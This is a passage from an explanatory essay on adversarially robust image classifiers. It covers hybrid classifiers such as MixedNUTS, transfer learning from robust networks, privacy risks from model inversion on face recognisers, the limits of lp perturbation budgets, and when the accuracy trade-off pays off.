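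With α = 0.6, that lead has to exceed 0.67. Suppose an attack makes the standard classifier label a dog as a frog, while the robust classifier still gives "dog" 0.85 and "frog" 0.05. The lead is 0.80, so the mixture outputs "dog". On an unmodified photograph of a cat, suppose the robust classifier gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40, while the standard classifier outputs "cat". The lead for "dog" is only 0.05, so the mixture outputs "cat".

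This depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong on an ordinary image. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in robust models with many designs. Standard classifiers, however, can be more confident in a wrong answer under attack than in right answers on ordinary images.

MixedNUTS widens the difference by rescaling the robust classifier's scores, pushing the low ones towards zero and raising the rest to a power. A class with a clear lead then gains probability, while two classes with close scores lose it. Only three numbers and α need setting, and Bai and colleagues chose them by trying 512 combinations on a small set of images, requiring the mixture to keep about 98.5% of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack.

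| | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust classifier alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, robust classifier alone | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On ImageNet, the mixture made 12.1% fewer mistakes on unmodified images and 2.6% more under attack. The extra computation per prediction can be as low as 25%. An ordinary attack might fail on such a mixture just because the all-or-nothing step has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted AutoAttack to get around this problem and used this stronger version to measure the robustness of MixedNUTS.

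Hybrids come closest to the best standard model in clean accuracy on both CIFAR leaderboards at 8/255. An earlier hybrid by the same group requires an extra trained network to set the mixing weight. It reaches 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but its robust accuracy is only 38.72% according to RobustBench.

A hybrid still uses non-robust features to settle the cases in which the robust classifier is unsure. An attacker can flip many of those cases, but the robust classifier would often have got them wrong anyway, so the hybrid loses little robustness. This fits the idea that non-robust features provide some of the accuracy that adversarial training gives up. It also means that part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from using a single network. But a single network can do as well with better training. On CIFAR-100, Wu, Song and colleagues' vision transformer is almost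 as accurate as MixedNUTS and more robust.

### Starting points for other tasks

Most people who need an image network adapt one already trained on ImageNet to their own problem, which researchers call transfer learning. A network that is less accurate on ImageNet usually makes a worse starting point, but Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks are an exception.

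Researchers adapted standard and robust networks to twelve image datasets, either by freezing the network and fitting a linear classifier to its last-layer values or by retraining all the weights. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs for six of the datasets.

| New task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Retrained, standard | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
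| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Car models | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Pet breeds | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

When the networks were frozen, the robust ones did better than the standard ones on all twelve datasets, by 5.2 points on average, or 2.7 points without the two CIFAR datasets. When the networks were fully retrained, the average advantage across all twelve fell to about 0.8 points, and the standard network did slightly better on two datasets. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting objects and tracing their outlines.

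Salman and colleagues picked the best ℓ2 training budget for each dataset, which gave the robust models one more setting to tune. They chose it with separate random seeds, so lucky runs can't explain the gains. The best budget varied widely. It was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly a tenth of that for most of the others.

Image size probably explains much of this. A 32-by-32 image has to be enlarged to fit an ImageNet network, so each original pixel covers many new ones and the classes end up further apart in ℓ2 distance. A network that ignores fairly large changes can still tell them apart. Salman and colleagues tested this by shrinking all twelve datasets to CIFAR size and enlarging them again. The relation between training budget and accuracy then looked much more similar across the datasets. For a task that depends on fine detail in sharp photographs, a large training budget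 would make the network ignore useful detail.

When robustness is fixed, ImageNet accuracy still matters for transfer. Among six architectures adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3, the ones more accurate on ImageNet also did better on CIFAR-10. Robustness seems to be a separate advantage, in some cases large enough to outweigh a big loss of ImageNet accuracy. One architecture scored 73.66% on ImageNet with standard training and 56.78% with adversarial training, but after retraining on CIFAR-10, the robust version scored 97.27% and the standard version 96.08%. Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust networks share features with many other networks also suggests that robustness helps transfer, though neither study explains why.

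These are gains in standard accuracy. A network's vulnerability to attack also largely carries over to new tasks if the network stays frozen. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets trained on ImageNet with different methods, and found that the most vulnerable ones on ImageNet were also the most vulnerable when fitted with a linear classifier for another task. For the most resistant method, MoCoV3, attacks on individual images reduced performance by 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the new tasks.

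Many people build classifiers on the same few public networks. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes attackers who download such a network, compute one perturbation and use it against any classifier derived from the network, even after fine-tuning. If a public network were robust, everyone who used it would benefit from the same adversarial training. Kumano has proved that a single adversarially trained transformer can handle new tasks robustly without further adversarial training, but the proof covers only Gaussian classes.

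### Photographs taken under new conditions

There is little good evidence that robust classifiers cope better when photographs change for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera, unusual lighting or an odd viewpoint. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on adversarial attacks and on shifted datasets. Among models with the same architecture, those that were better at resisting attacks coped worse with natural changes. Pretraining on more data or without labels helped with natural changes.

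Results on artificially corrupted images are more mixed. Adversarial training helped on four of the five corrupted biomedical datasets but lowered the accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail, which is mostly what blur and noise disturb. This doesn't help the network recognize a cow photographed on a beach, because the misleading background is large and easy to see, and the network has fewer other patterns to use.

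### Gradients that people can read

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels shows which small changes would raise the score most. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the list of weights. In the earlier Gaussian example, the standard classifier's gradient therefore lay almost entirely along the brittle second coordinate, while the blended classifier's had components along both. For photographs, a standard network's gradient tends to look like noise to a person, while a robust network's tends to follow the object.

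Salman and colleagues summarise two findings about robust networks. Changing an image to activate one last-layer feature of a robust network produces recognisable patterns without any added smoothing. Researchers can also roughly reconstruct a photograph from a robust network's last-layer values, but not from a standard network's. The reconstruction uses the same kind of gradient descent that Ilyas and colleagues used to build the robustified set.

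Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another, gives a more practical test. It adjusts pixels until the early layers of a network respond to the new picture as they do to the one being imitated. In the Distill exchange, Reiichiro Nakano showed that this works with robust ResNets but fails with standard ones. VGG, an older standard network, also works well, perhaps because its early layers are fairly robust too. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small attack can move each layer's values, relative to how much those values typically differ between two images. They found that VGG's first few layers were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. When they ran style transfer with one layer at a time, it worked with the robust layers but not with VGG's later, less robust ones.

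All this makes it easier to see what a robust network responds to. But an auditor would need to get better at predicting the network's mistakes, and we can't tell from the pictures whether looking at them helps people do that. A clear picture can also reassure people about a network that relies on the wrong visible pattern, such as a background.

### Faces that an attacker can reconstruct

If images are easy to recover from a robust network, private training images may be too. In a model inversion attack, someone who has the weights of a face-recognition network tries to find out what a person looks like by searching for an image that the network confidently assigns to that person. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that non-robust features protect against this attack.

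Researchers had assumed that training faces can be reconstructed from a network because it stores too much about its training images. Torp and colleagues present three experiments against that view. First, they measured how strongly a network's internal values depend on its training images, and found that the defences that best prevented reconstruction hardly lowered this dependence. When they retuned a defence called BiDO to lower it, the defence worked less well. Second, they trained networks on randomly permuted labels, which a network can fit only by memorising the data, and attempts to reconstruct faces failed. Third, they deleted about 97.8% of the pixels in every training image before training. A separate network still recognised 59.2% of the reconstructions as the right person, compared with 63.4% for a network of about the same accuracy trained on whole images.

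They then used adversarial examples to test networks with existing privacy defences. The table shows results for a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a tiny ℓ∞ budget of 0.0005, because every network scored zero at 8/255.

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Reconstructions recognised | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
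| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

Defences that hid the faces better left the network more vulnerable. Across 18 networks, standard accuracy and robust accuracy at three small budgets together accounted for about 93% of the variation in leakage, though that is a lot of explanatory terms for 18 data points. Defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients didn't follow the pattern.

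Torp and colleagues give stronger evidence from a controlled experiment that reversed adversarial training. At each step they perturbed an image towards a random wrong class. They kept the usual loss on the original image and added a term that rewarded the network for predicting the wrong class on the perturbed one. This amounts to training on Ilyas and colleagues' random-target set and the ordinary photographs at once. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, five with the extra term. On average, the term cut the share of recognised reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%.

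An attacker who reconstructs a face needs visible features, so a network that relies more on features people can't see reveals less. Torp and colleagues infer that robust networks may be inherently bad for privacy. This is plausible, given how well people can invert robust networks, but these comparisons include no adversarially trained network. The adversarial perturbations they test are also all smaller than one brightness step, so the networks' differences in brittleness are measured at a scale far below the one adversarial training targets. The inversion attack recovers a person's appearance rather than a particular photograph, and other privacy risks may behave differently. Anyone who plans to publish the weights of an adversarially trained face recogniser should still run an inversion attack on it first.

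### What an ℓp budget leaves out

Every robust accuracy figure here is for small changes measured in one norm. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in the Distill exchange that researchers need to broaden their definition of robustness. Real attackers can rotate a picture, cover part of it or use a different one, and real conditions change in ways that no ℓp norm describes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that ℓp changes are a very small subset of those a classifier should withstand. They said they had aimed to show that classifiers use patterns people can't see, and that finding other kinds of useful but incomprehensible patterns would support their case.

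The reply is adequate as a defense of the science of non-robust features, but the criticism still applies for an engineer who wants a classifier that is hard to fool. An ℓp budget can even do harm, because it may include changes to the input that should change the classifier's answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied that problem on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5 has size 0.35. A classifier that gives the same answer for every change up to 0.4 counts as robust under the usual definition, but it will mislabel the new 5 as a 3.

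To make such images, they took a test digit, found the closest training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically generated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

One published network came with a proof that it would keep the correct test label on at least 87% of digits under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that made people see a different digit, and in those cases keeping the original label is an error.

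Ordinary adversarial training had a similar effect. At a budget of 0.3, the automatic method changed people's answer for 21 digits. A standard network gave the new answer on a third of them, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it on none. The sample is small, but networks trained with larger budgets consistently did worse.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this with the opposite of a non-robust feature. In their example, one number, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true class. A second number equals +1 or −1 and agrees with the class 99% of the time in the collected data, but hardly ever outside it. A classifier that uses only the second number is 99% accurate under any ℓ∞ change below 1. But a change of 0.6 can move the first number from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true class, while the second only falls from 1 to 0.4. The second number is overly robust because it predicts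 the label in the dataset but is harder to change than the label itself. Digit datasets are prone to this because every image has been centred and straightened, so unusual digits never appear. Training with shifted and rotated digits helped, but the robust networks still did worse than a standard one on the altered images.

How much this matters for photographs depends on the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues point to work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and to a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below both, but the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid at that budget still make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Pushing for higher scores at 8/255 would therefore partly reward a network for ignoring changes that people can see.

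### When the exchange is worth making

A rough calculation shows how common attacks must be before a robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. Assume that a standard classifier gets every attacked image wrong and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust classifier is better once

attacked images / ordinary images > (standard accuracy lost) / (robust accuracy).

On CIFAR-10, the best standard model scores 99.50% on clean images, while Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. If the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust network loses 5.82 points on clean images and gains 73.71 on attacked ones, so attacks would have to make up about 7% of all images for the two to be equally accurate overall. On CIFAR-100, the share is about a third for the best single network on the leaderboard and about a quarter for MixedNUTS.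 Hardly any ordinary application faces that many attacks. For sorting holiday photographs or counting cars, adversarial training loses more accuracy than it gains, and Bai and colleagues note that companies rarely deploy robust models.

The result can reverse if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it does a hundred times as much, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops to about one image in 1,300. This is the best argument for robust classifiers, since standard ones have no resistance to changes that nobody would notice. It applies where someone has a reason to fool the system and can alter the pixels directly, as with a filter that screens uploaded images. The argument is stronger when the classifier builds on a public network, because an attacker can then prepare the perturbation on their own computer.

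The best argument against robust classifiers is that, even in these uses, they are unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who can choose which images to submit and keep trying. At a robust accuracy of 73.71%, an attacker who tries ten different images has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes are independent. The attacker can also use perturbations larger than 8/255. If the operator needs to keep attackers out, a robust classifier can only make attacks harder, and it makes more errors on honest users' images. It makes most sense there as one layer among several, with a hybrid to limit the errors.

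When no attacker is expected, the reasons to use a robust network are its side effects. One is worth trying as a frozen starting point for a new task, especially with low-resolution images, because public robust networks exist and testing one takes little effort. A robust network is also a reasonable choice for editing images or studying what a network has learned. It doesn't replace varied training data when conditions change.
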